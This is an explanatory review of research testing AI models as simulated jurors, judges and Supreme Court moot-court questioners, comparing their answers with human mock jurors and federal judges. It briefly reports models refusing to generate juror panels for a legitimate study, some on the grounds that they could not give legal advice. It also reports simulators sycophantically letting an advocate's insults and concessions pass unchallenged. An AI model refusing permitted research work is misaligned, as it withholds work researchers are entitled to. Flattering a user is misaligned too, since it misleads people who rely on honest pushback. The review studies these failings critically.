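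With around 230 people and 500 model answers per question, small differences can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. The team measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means neither tends to be higher. Most questions fell between 0.2 and 0.8. The exceptions were a charity's legal fees and the detention of immigrants (both 0.94), the error in a used car's odometer (0.82) and a car maker's spending on safety (0.17).

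Some of the typical answers were far apart:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
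| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well but lean toward the government and corporations. The first conclusion is generous. An earlier draft of their paper stated that no question produced a wildly different average or median, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 10 days and 90. The models' answers usually fell within the range of human answers, but that range is wide.

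The models' lean toward the government may come from recalled law rather than bias. Federal immigration law gives the government a 90-day period to remove someone after a removal order, and many state statutes require 24 hours' notice from a landlord, which is what most of the models answered. These answers are probably in the models' training data, although the Duke team argued in the draft that such answers are unlikely to be there the way the minimum age for a senator is. If so, the models were reporting the law when the researchers wanted to know what seems reasonable. A user would still get a more government-friendly answer than the public would give. But the remedy would differ, because a persona or a plainer question might suppress recalled law and would do less about a real political lean.

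The recalled rules would also explain why some of the models' answers hardly varied. People's answers on the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park were typically $75 away from their median, while at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50. On immigrant detention, however, the models disagreed with one another more than people did.

The Duke team also scored how closely the models' answers resembled those of each demographic group, with 1 for an identical pattern. The models were slightly closer to white participants than to others (0.702 against 0.686), and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those without one (0.706 against 0.687). They were also slightly closer to men and to people over 44. The human groups differed significantly from one another on only three of the 25 questions.

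### Whether the models had read the answers

All three experiments that Arbel repeated appeared in 2020 or 2021, before developers trained the models he tested. Law reviews are easy to find online, and Jaeger printed his cases in full in an appendix. A model might therefore match the human results because its training data included them, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

Arbel gives several reasons to doubt that the models memorized their answers. A model cannot store all the text it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 15 trillion word fragments, so it has to compress that text into general patterns. Each session also contains only one version of a case, so the model has no access to the contrast under study. And the human results conflict with what legal texts teach, which makes it unlikely that the models were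 repeating doctrine.

None of these fully answers the objection. Compression prevents a model from storing everything, but the model can still retain a result that many articles repeat. Separate sessions keep a model from comparing versions, but it could still recognize a single case from an article in its training data. The argument about doctrine covers memorized law but not memorized studies, which are the concern here.

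The errors in the size of the effects are better evidence for Arbel's side. Jaeger's abstract reports that cost never affected people's judgments, so a model repeating his findings should have ignored cost, but the newer models were influenced by it. The evidence from the other two experiments is less clear. Someone who had read only a summary of Sommers's work would know that people see more consent after a material lie, but not how much more. The models also got the direction right and the amount wrong. The improvement between the two versions of the article is consistent with either explanation, because newer models are more capable and have also had more time to pick up discussion of her study.

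GPT-4's success at predicting social science experiments gives some reassurance, since it extended to studies that the model could not have read.

The Duke study offers a partial check for contamination within law, since its human answers date from 2026 and its models from 2024 and 2025. The models were systematically too high or too low on eight of Tobia's thirteen questions, whose human answers had been public since 2018, and on eleven of the twelve new questions. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could the choice of topics, because the new questions include policing, immigration and non-compete clauses, where the models may have had more law to recall. The typical gap was also nearly the same size in both groups. The chance that a model's answer exceeds a person's differed from 0.5 by an average of 0.16 on the old questions and 0.18 on the new ones.

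A cleaner test would repeat Arbel's design with cases that were unpublished when the models were trained, and collect the human verdicts after training. It would also need to include facts that people ignore, because the newer models he tested erred most clearly on one such fact, the cost of a precaution.

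## How closely simulated jurors match human mock jurors

Jurors have to judge what is reasonable, but in a criminal trial they mostly decide whom to believe and what the evidence proves. Researchers have tested simulated jurors on these decisions, using a robbery confession, a sexual assault trial and several hundred invented crimes, and compared their answers with those of human mock jurors. Some models came fairly close and others were far off. On the same case, one model could be harsher than the mock jurors and another more lenient.

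### A co-defendant's confession

The most detailed comparison concerns a problem with trying two people together. Suppose George tells the police that he and William committed a robbery, then does not testify at their joint trial. Jurors are allowed to use the confession against George, but William's lawyer cannot cross-examine George about it, and the Constitution's Confrontation Clause gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Judges usually responded by telling jurors to ignore the confession when they considered the case against William.

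In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that this instruction does not protect William if the confession names him, because jurors are unlikely to disregard the confession. Later cases concerned how well a prosecutor must disguise the name. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the Court allowed a confession that implicated the other defendant only in combination with later evidence. It rejected replacing the name with a blank space in *Gray v. Maryland* (1998) and accepted the words "the other person" in *Samia v. United States* (2023). All four rulings depend on the justices' beliefs about how jurors react to particular words.

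In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tested how people react to these wordings and whether AI models react the same way. They recruited about 1,200 American adults eligible for federal juries through the online survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one version of a short account of George and William's trial. In three versions, George told the police "Me and William committed the robbery", with William's name left in, replaced by "the other person", or replaced by a blank. In the fourth, George described a conversation with a man called John on the drive to the crime, and William then testified that he knew the two were talking but could not hear them over the radio. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the statement made them to find William guilty.

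The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the same accounts, along with each participant's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education, but not age. Each participant thus had three simulated counterparts, one from each model. Newer models have since replaced these three models.

Harrington and Stillwell measured the match in two ways. The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between a model's rating and the rating of the person it was imitating, regardless of which is higher. The *mean signed error* keeps the direction of each difference, so it shows whether a model's ratings run high or low overall. If a model gives 5 where one person gave 8, and 7 where another gave 4, its mean absolute error is 3, but its mean signed error is 0 because −3 and +3 cancel out.

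| Who answered | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| People, measured from their own average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Nearly all of Claude's error came from the two confessions that hid William's name, which used a blank or "the other person" instead. On these, people's average ratings ranged from 5.8 to 6.8, depending on their education, while Claude's stayed between 1.7 and 2.0. On the other two versions, Claude's averages were within a point of people's, but the researchers pooled those versions, so errors in opposite directions could have canceled out.

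In one explanation, Claude said that George's statement did not mention William by name, "so it provides no evidence linking William to the robbery". The human mock jurors presumably noticed that William was the only other person on trial. A prosecutor defending the wording approved in *Samia* could have used Claude's panel to argue that the wording barely affects jurors, but the human mock jurors' answers would have contradicted that claim.

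The models' recall of legal rules probably distorted some of their answers about negligence, but it does not explain this error well. The Supreme Court treats a blank as more dangerous than "the other person", but Claude rated both as nearly harmless. Harrington and Stillwell suspect that Anthropic's safety instructions to the model caused the error, though they concede that they cannot know.

### What the 2.03 means

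The figure for people, 2.03, is the average distance between each person's rating and the human average. Someone who had the survey results and predicted the average for everybody would score 2.03 without simulating anyone. Harrington and Stillwell misread the figure when they call it a "human noise floor" and conclude that even GPT-4.1 is less consistent than real jurors.

A better comparison is with a second human being. Suppose the researchers had predicted each participant's rating by asking another person chosen at random from the same group. Both people would sit some distance from the average, often on opposite sides of it, so the typical gap between them would be larger than 2.03. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the gap is

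2.03 × √2 ≈ 2.87

The multiplier depends on the shape of the spread, but it is always at least 1. By this standard, GPT-4.1's error of 2.52 is somewhat smaller than another person's would be, Gemini's 2.93 is about the same, and only Claude's is clearly larger.

This result is weaker evidence for GPT-4.1 than it seems, because the measure favors a model whose answers cluster near the average over one that reproduces the real spread. A perfect simulation of the jury pool would score worse than a model that always gave the average rating. The measure is useful for guessing one juror's rating, but a lawyer who wants to know how many jurors out of a hundred would find the confession damning needs to compare the full spread of simulated answers with that of human answers.

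GPT-4.1's near-zero signed error may be misleading too. In several large groups, every simulated juror gave the confession that named William a 9. Human ratings for that version and the one about the drive, pooled together, averaged about 6, so GPT-4.1 probably rated the named confession too high. If so, it must have rated some of the others too low, and the errors canceled out.

### Errors by group

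Harrington and Stillwell report that some models did worse when imitating jurors who were poor, less educated or from ethnic minorities. Their tables only weakly support this. Claude's mean absolute error was 3.69 for people earning under $25,000 and 3.34 for those earning $100,000 or more. It was 3.49 for people with only a high school diploma and 3.10 for those with graduate degrees. Gemini's error was 3.28 for Hispanic participants and 2.87 for white ones, but it was lower for the poorest group (2.73) than for the richest (3.15). A rough calculation from the standard errors in the article suggests that chance could account for each of these gaps.

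Each model's overall lean was much larger. Leaving aside the 14 nonbinary participants, Claude underrated the evidence for every group in the tables, by 1.8 to 2.6 points. Gemini overrated it for every group, by 0.4 to 1.2 points, and GPT-4.1 stayed within half a point of the human average. The models showed no sign of a partisan slant, though a robbery case gives little reason to expect one.

The article also gives group averages that conflict with these tables. In one passage, Gemini's simulated Black jurors average 5.51 and its white jurors 7.80, a gap about three times the human gap of 0.73. In the tables, Gemini overrated the evidence by nearly the same amount for both groups (0.82 and 0.73), so its gap must have been close to the human one. The tables are safer to rely on because their figures agree with one another.

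All 46 simulated Black jurors who read the named confession gave a 9, as did all 33 jurors with only a high school diploma and all 64 in the $50,000 to $75,000 income bracket. Harrington and Stillwell infer from the first result that race determined the model's answer, but GPT-4.1 more likely gave almost everyone a 9, whatever the persona. This would be a case of lost disagreement, in which simulated people differ from one another less than real people do.

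### Jurors the models invented

The researchers used real people's traits only because their original plan failed. In the spring and early summer of 2025, they asked older versions of the three models to invent panels of twenty jurors that resembled a federal jury pool. Claude refused most of the time, and the models sometimes refused on the grounds that they could not give legal advice.

The panels they did get were odd. One juror was 102 years old and worked as both a marine biologist and a DJ. Another was a white man in his forties named Michael Scott who managed a paper company in Scranton, Pennsylvania, like the lead character of the television comedy *The Office*. Activists and podcasters were common, while the retail workers, drivers and office administrators who fill real jury pools were scarce.

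Harrington and Stillwell improved the mix of simulated jurors by feeding in census and occupational statistics and discarding jurors who did not fit. This reduced the share of nonbinary jurors, for example, to about one in fifty. From early trials, they still had the informal impression that simulated people were voicing stereotypical opinions. A lawyer can avoid the worst of this by choosing the jurors' traits herself. She should also ask any company that sells simulated panels where its jurors come from.

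### A model trained on the survey

Harrington and Stillwell used the rest of their funding to further train Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download and modify, on the 1,200 survey responses. They paired each question with the average or most common human answer. They report that after this training, several of the model's answers were statistically consistent with people's, and its error for some groups fell from 40% to less than 10%.

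These gains are hard to interpret because Harrington and Stillwell tested the model on its training material. They acknowledge that they had no *validation set* (answers kept out of training and used only for testing) and plan to create one once they have collected more than 5,000 responses. Until then, nobody can tell whether the model has learned how people weigh a confession or only the average answers to four questions.

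Setting aside some participants would only partly solve this, since they read the same four confessions as everyone else. Lawyers need predictions about wording that nobody has tested in a survey. A more informative test would train the model on three of the confessions and have it predict people's ratings of the fourth.

### A sexual assault trial on paper

Mock jurors in the confession study read a single paragraph. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) used material closer to a real trial, an eight-page transcript with juror instructions, opening and closing statements, and witness testimony. The transcript came from a 2023 experiment by Fraser and colleagues about a man accused of sexual assault. The human jurors were 752 university students, according to the commentary *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*, so they were probably younger and better educated than a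 typical jury.

Fraser's team had written 24 versions of the transcript, varying the defendant's race (Black or white), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the event and the accusation (5, 20 or 35 years). Sun and colleagues ran each version 32 times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a total of 2,304 answers. Each answer included a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict.

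The models convicted in 21% of their answers, while the students had convicted 49% of the time. Yet the models gave guilt a higher average probability, about 64% against the students' 59%. Sun and colleagues infer that the models applied a higher standard of proof, and the numbers support this. If jurors convict whenever their probability of guilt passes some threshold, and the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, the threshold was about 60% for the students and 74% for the models. Some of the models wrote that an acquittal did not mean the man was innocent, only that the prosecution had not met its burden. That may be how jurors ought to reason, but a defense lawyer who relied on the models would have overestimated the chance of acquittal.

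The 21% also combines results from very different models. The study's text reports no significant difference between their verdicts, but its regression table lists Claude's odds of convicting (convictions divided by acquittals) as only one or two percent of o1's. Claude must have acquitted almost every time, so GPT-4o and o1 together must have convicted in roughly three answers out of ten.

Each model's guilt ratings also varied far less than the students' did. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for the students, depending on the version. Claude's ratings may have varied so little partly because the researchers used a lower randomness setting for it than for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues see consistency as a possible advantage if courts ever wanted machines to decide cases, but it is a drawback in a rehearsal, where the lawyer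 is trying to find the jurors who will disagree.

#### Which facts moved the verdict

The number of accusers had by far the largest effect. The models' odds of convicting were about 18 times as high with five accusers as with one, and Fraser's students had also been much more likely to convict with five. Perhaps unexpectedly, both the models and the students were harsher toward white defendants. The models' odds of convicting a white defendant were 1.58 times their odds of convicting a Black one, though race made no significant difference in Claude's probability ratings.

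The length of the delay had no robust effect on the students, but the models' odds of convicting were 1.6 times as high after 5 years as after 35. The models rated the accuser's memory as stronger when she had come forward sooner, which partly explained the effect. They were also slightly more likely to convict the dentist than the landscaper (an odds ratio of 1.25), while the students showed no robust difference.

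This resembles the negligence experiment, in which the cost of a precaution influenced newer models but not people. Here, though, the difference may be smaller than it appears. The models' probability of guilt fell by only about 1.4 points with each increase in the delay, from 5 to 20 to 35 years. The students' answers varied too much for an effect that small to be detectable with only about 250 people per delay, so the students may have reacted to the delay as much as the models did.

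Sun and colleagues also showed the models two transcripts at once, identical except for one fact, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. o1 consistently picked the landscaper over the dentist, but when it judged each man in a separate session, it leaned toward convicting the dentist. A lawyer who asked o1 to compare two versions of a case in one conversation could therefore get the opposite of a simulated panel's result.

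Before giving a verdict, the models had to answer nine other questions, including how credible the defendant was and how worried they were about appearing racist. Such questions could steer the verdict, but they probably did not cause the low conviction rate, because GPT-4o and Claude convicted in only 26% of answers in a pilot study without them.

### Commercial simulated jurors

Trial lawyers are more likely to buy a finished product than to write their own prompts. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) compared commercial AI jurors' predictions in two cases with people's decisions. According to a short commentary by the law firm Holland & Hart, the researchers found that the predictions were often far from the human decisions and that the tools "differ among each other and even within themselves".

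If two tools predict opposite verdicts in the same case, at least one is wrong, and the lawyer cannot tell which from the predictions alone. Disagreement between runs of the same tool is harder to judge. Twelve real juries hearing the same case would also differ, so a good simulation should not produce the same verdict every time. This variation becomes a fault when the vendor reports one run as the answer. The commentary gives no error rates, so it is unclear how far apart the tools were, and two cases are too few to rank them.

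The writer at Holland & Hart adds a reason to expect such failures. Language models do well on questions that people have often answered in writing, such as how to change a car's oil. Nobody has written about how jurors will react to a particular client's case, so the models can only guess from commentary on other cases.

This is true, but GPT-4's success with survey experiments it could not have read suggests that models can sometimes extend what they know to new material. The writer prefers the judgment of an experienced jury consultant, but a consultant also reasons from other cases, and the commentary does not measure how often consultants are right.

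In *The Future of Litigation*, Reeves and Yeykelis report a more favorable result from a vendor's own test. In a single mock trial, human and simulated jurors both split 7 to 5 for the defendant.

### When the defendant speaks

Defense lawyers often have to decide whether a client should address the jury, and recent models give conflicting answers. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases for testing simulated jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them and sent 67 back for rewriting. Each case had two alternative defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who defied it. Each defendant had a statement of about fifteen sentences pleading justification, remorse or both.

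Twelve simulated jurors, ranging from very conservative to very liberal, judged every case with and without the statement. They could acquit or choose from a list of charges. The lawyer had scored each possible verdict for severity, from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crimes). The effect of a statement is the severity of the verdict without it minus the severity with it, so a positive number means the statement led to a more lenient verdict.

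Across the 20 models, the average effect of the defendant speaking ranged from +0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3. Speaking helped the defendant on average in only five models. Most verdicts did not change. With Gemini 3 Flash, 15% became milder and 5% harsher, while with Qwen3, 11% became milder and 19% harsher. Simulated jurors who became harsher often treated an apology as an admission or found the defendant's statement inconsistent with the evidence.

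The averages are small on a 15-point scale, but a lawyer would act on whether they are positive or negative. She would put the client on the stand if she relied on Gemini 3 Flash and keep him silent if she relied on Qwen3.

The study's main experiment involved no human jurors, so it cannot show which of these models is right. In one small check, twelve American lay people judged 25 of the more familiar cases, first without the statement and then with it, and their verdicts became slightly harsher on average. The table compares the lay people with some of the models.

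| Who judged | Effect of the statement, 25 cases | Effect of the statement, all 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve people | −0.29 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| Grok-4.3 | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.65 | −0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.87 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3 | −0.92 | −0.59 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human mock jurors almost exactly. That is weak evidence for choosing it, because with 20 models so widely spread, one or two were bound to land near any human figure. Grok-4.3 was just as close on the 25 cases, but on the full set its effect had the opposite sign. Whether a statement helps depends on the case as well as the model.

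The check has other weaknesses. The same people judged each case twice, so they knew that only the statement was new and may have felt they ought to respond to it. The models were also told to "especially consider" the defendant's speech, so some of the measured effect may come from that phrase.

The check also could not test the strongest pattern among the models, in which simulated jurors became more lenient toward defendants whose background fitted their own politics, because nearly all twelve people were political moderates. The paper also suggests that people reading a text tend to overlook the defendant's background, while a model playing a persona responds to it as if the defendant were a real person. But if people and models read the same page and only the models react to the background, the models do not match the people. That difference could count in the models' favor only if someone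 showed that jurors in a courtroom react as the models do.

### From a page of text to a trial

Even a model that matched mock jurors perfectly on these tasks might not match a real jury, because the mock jurors knew that nobody would go to prison and had far less to consider.

Witnesses are the largest omission. In the confession study, the account told readers that they found George credible, which settled a question real jurors would have to argue over. It also left out the judge's instruction to disregard the confession when considering William, even though the *Bruton* line of cases is about whether jurors can follow that instruction. The sexual assault transcript included testimony, but jurors who read it could not hear a witness hesitate or watch her face. JuryBench replaces testimony and cross-examination with a single speech, and its author notes that emotion and remorse may have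 more effect when jurors can see the speaker.

A real trial can take days or weeks, and jurors forget things, get bored and change their minds as the evidence comes in. A model reads eight pages at once and can refer to any line when it answers. Its memory advantage would probably grow with a longer record, making it less like a juror late in a long trial.

In the three studies with published designs, the simulated jurors answered alone, while real jurors must reach a verdict together, so small errors in predicting individuals can become large errors in predicting juries. If each juror has a 49% chance of favoring conviction when deliberations begin, the students' rate in the sexual assault study, a majority of twelve will favor it about 36% of the time. At the models' rate of 21%, that would happen in about one trial in 200. Having chatbots deliberate would not necessarily fix this. UNC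 School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes three chatbots that deliberated and unanimously acquitted a teenager whom a real judge had found guilty.

The age of the models also limits the findings. Newer versions have replaced GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, so the specific errors that the confession and sexual assault studies found may no longer occur. JuryBench covers models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but some of these already have successors.

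Newer models do not always simulate jurors better. GPT-4.1 matched people better than Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, although the researchers used versions of those two designed for more elaborate reasoning. Sun and colleagues expected o1, the strongest reasoner of their three models, to be the least biased, but it was not. Each new version needs its own comparison with people. Harrington and Stillwell point out that the older models behind their invented panels are no longer available through the usual channels, so that part of their work is hard to repeat.

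## How closely simulated judges match real ones

Many arguments go to a judge rather than a jury, including those on motions to dismiss, summary judgment and appeals. A lawyer preparing one would like to preview the judge's reaction. A *simulated judge* is a model that answers as a judge would, either a judge in general or a particular one.

Imitating a judge differs from imitating a juror. Lawyers often know which judge will hear a case and can read that judge's past opinions, whereas they know little about jurors until they meet them in the courtroom. Judges also have to follow *precedent*, the earlier decisions of courts on the same question, and usually give written reasons. A model's knowledge of legal doctrine seems to distort its imitation of lay people, but should help it imitate judges.

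Researchers can simulate a particular judge from the judge's written record. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy* (2026) scores each of a Supreme Court justice's opinions on fourteen tendencies and combines the scores into a profile. A model then uses the profile to predict the justice's yes-or-no answer in a later case. The profile draws only on opinions that predate the case, so it cannot reveal the answer. However, the model's training data may include the decision. The researchers tell the model not to use the actual outcome, but this instruction does not remove what the model learned in training.

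### An appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had an hour to decide an appeal modeled on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help toward the crimes.

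Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent, which was legally relevant, and the defendant's character, which was not supposed to be. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, who regretted the war's violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The judges also received a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction.

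Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times on GPT-4o. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model to read in full, so it received summaries of them along with the original facts and briefs. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report. It includes 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn also tested.

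| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic, precedent for reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o loosely followed precedent. It upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when precedent supported doing so and in 76% when it did not, and it treated the two defendants almost alike. The judges, by contrast, upheld Horvat's conviction 56% of the time and Vuković's 93% of the time, and precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions.

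Suppose Horvat's lawyer had used GPT-4o to preview his appeal when the precedent was against him. All 25 runs upheld the conviction, so she might have told him to give up, yet six of the ten judges who read that version reversed it. She might also have cut the pages about his remorse, since replacing him with Vuković changed the rate at which the model upheld the conviction by only 4 points, compared with 60 points among the judges. Simulated jurors often matched the direction of an effect but not its size, while GPT-4o missed this effect.

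Ten judges is a small sample, and all 31 judges in the study were playing a role on an unfamiliar foreign tribunal. Posner and Saran concede that remorse could be legally relevant if it suggests that the defendant never meant to aid the crimes. However, no judge wrote that, and none mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

GPT-4o may have failed to match the judges because judicial opinions contain only the reasons judges are willing to publish. A model trained on them learns how judges justify decisions but may learn little about what else influences them. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o absorbed this "official story" of judging. It mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, while the judges did so in 61% of theirs. A profile built from a judge's published opinions would have the same limitation.

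### Prompting the model to judge like a judge

Posner and Saran tried six ways of making GPT-4o behave more like the judges. In the original experiment, its rates differed from the judges' by an average of 21 points across the four versions.

Asking the model to forecast how 25 judges would vote made the match slightly worse, with an average gap of 23 points. The model predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions and 17 in the fourth, so the forecast barely depended on the facts. Perhaps it was relying on knowing that appeals courts uphold most decisions.

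The researchers then told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. The gap fell to 18 points, the smallest of any attempt, but only because the model stopped following precedent. It still treated the two defendants alike, often acknowledging Horvat's reconciliation work and then dismissing it as irrelevant.

GPT-4o could describe other ways of judging but did not adopt them when told to. Posner and Saran gave it a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide whether trapped cave explorers are guilty of murder for killing and eating a companion. They then asked how the five would rule on Horvat's case, with precedent against him, and GPT-4o predicted two votes to uphold, two to reverse and one abstention. When they told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. A legal realist should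 be willing to depart from formal rules for moral or practical reasons, but in that role GPT-4o gave moral and practical reasons for following the rule.

Asking GPT-4o to respond as a subject in a social science experiment did not make it sensitive to sympathy either. The only prompt that did asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar rather than a judge. Posner and Saran say this brought GPT-4o closer to the judges, but they also describe the model as agreeing more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did. Unless their description contains a mistake, none of the six prompts reproduced the judges' behavior.

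### Newer models follow the law more strictly

Posner and Saran also ran the appeal on newer models, most of which could read the full documents. Twelve of the fourteen runs produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the judges' by about 60 points on average, nearly three times GPT-4o's gap. A model that followed the precedent every time would differ by 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time.

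GPT-4.1 was the exception. At one randomness setting, it came within 7 points of the judges on average, but at a slightly lower setting the gap was 25 points and the model tended to do the opposite of what the precedent supported. A lawyer could not have known which setting to trust.

A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a routine one. Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a car accident in which a passenger was badly hurt. Her damages for pain and similar losses were $750,000, but Kansas law capped them at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap. Depending on the version of the case, the court had to apply either a firm rule that selected the state where the accident happened or a looser standard that favored the state where both parties lived.

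GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state in every run, while the judges chose it 52% of the time, close to chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran point out that some of the judges' departures may not be mistakes, because a legal standard leaves room for discretion.

The difference matters a great deal in settlement talks. A plaintiff who trusted GPT-5 would value her damages at $750,000 if the law pointed to Nebraska and at $250,000 if it pointed to Kansas. If the judges' 52% held in every version, the average awards would be:

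0.52 × $750,000 + 0.48 × $250,000 = $510,000

0.48 × $750,000 + 0.52 × $250,000 = $490,000

The two cases differ by $500,000 in the model's preview but by $20,000 in the judges' record. Real judges might follow the law more often if they had more than 50 minutes, so the true difference is probably somewhere in between. But the plaintiff can't tell from the model's unanimity how much real judges would disagree.

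### Rehearsing for the Supreme Court

Lawyers also use simulated judges to practice answering questions. Before an appellate hearing, an advocate usually rehearses in a *moot court*, where colleagues or former judges act as the judges. The best-known AI version was used by Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general who argued against President Trump's tariffs at the Supreme Court in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Katyal’s Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026), Katyal described in a TED Talk how he had prepared with an AI system trained on 25 years of Supreme Court papers. He showed its predicted questions beside the transcript, called some of them "almost verbatim", and credited the system with finding an argument that could win over Chief Justice John Roberts.

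Harvey, the company that built the system, says its lawyers and researchers worked with Katyal's team on a custom version called Harvey Moot. ABA Journal's *Neal Katyal draws criticism over TED Talk revealing AI use* reports that Katyal's side won 6–3 in February 2026.

One victory doesn't test the tool, because several elite law firms worked on the case and other parties filed dozens of supporting briefs. The matching questions are also hard to assess because, as University of Texas law professor Greil (2026) notes, Katyal never showed all the outputs. A system that produces hundreds of questions will get some nearly right, and nobody outside the team can count the misses. In *Supremely Cringe*, Lat (2026) reports that the commentator Sarah Isgur found apparent discrepancies between Katyal's account and the transcript.

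In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, a Princeton-led team (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) had already run a more systematic test, using transcripts from 62 recent Supreme Court cases. They gave models the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and asked them to produce that justice's next remark. Some models worked from a prompt alone, sometimes with a short description of the justice's philosophy. Others could also search the case files and look up the justice's voting record.

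Because a justice could reasonably ask many different questions at any moment, the researchers did not require simulated questions to match the real ones exactly. They measured realism partly by asking people to choose the more realistic of two remarks, drawn from both simulated and real ones. The best simulator won about 56% of its comparisons, and the justices' real remarks won 41%. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean the models outperformed the justices, because real justices sometimes make housekeeping comments, and a pointed legal question looks better beside one.

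The researchers measured the simulators' usefulness partly by the share of real issues their questions anticipated. For 30 stretches of argument, each simulator generated questions from the advocate's opening statement, three times for each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues raised in the real argument. When a question had to address every part of an issue to count, the best simulator covered 41% of the issues.

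In one tax case, for example, the issue was whether an appeals office's decisions were formal and binding or informal and without future effect. A simulated justice asked why part of such a decision could not be appealed. The question counted as a match on the broad measure but not the narrow one, because it wasn't about whether the decision was formal.

Both figures probably overstate the tools' performance somewhat. Each simulator had 27 chances to raise the issues in a stretch of argument, and the researchers did not penalize questions about issues that never came up. gpt-oss-120b, which judged whether a question covered an issue, was also one of the models tested, and it scored highest on this measure. The researchers did, however, check their automated graders against human judgments.

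The best simulators challenged more than 80% of the planted reasoning errors in seven of ten categories, but all of the simulators struggled to catch misused numbers and unrepresentative samples. Their questions were also less varied than the justices'. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues add in their June 2026 summary of the work in *Facts & Fictions* that the simulators almost never posed hypotheticals, which justices often use to find the limits of an advocate's position.

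The most serious weakness was sycophancy. The researchers wrote remarks in which the advocate insulted the court, provoked a justice politically or conceded much of the case to the other side. Even the best simulators objected to the insults less than 40% of the time, and to the provocations and concessions less than 10% of the time. Yet their questions were generally more combative than the justices' real ones, and this hostile tone can hide the sycophancy. Someone who practiced only with such a tool could concede much of her case without being challenged.

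The study offers little evidence that the models captured individual justices. Adding a description of the justice did not noticeably change the tone of the questions, although GPT-4o asked more neutral questions when simulating Roberts than when simulating Justice Samuel Alito. The people who rated realism had never argued before an appellate court, and nobody tested whether practice with the tool made advocates better.

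### Which arguments persuade a model

A lawyer might also ask a simulated judge to choose between two drafts of a brief. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) investigated what such a choice depends on, using fifteen appeals on which real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty models or model settings then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument from each side.

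The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate that won far more than half the time must have been winning on the quality of its arguments, not the strength of its side. They defined persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of times each advocate won and n is the number of contests between them. A score of 0 means that the two advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means that one always won. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, the score is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25.

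Every judge model could be persuaded. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, the more successful advocate won 63% to 91% of the time. GPT-5.1 was generally the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least.

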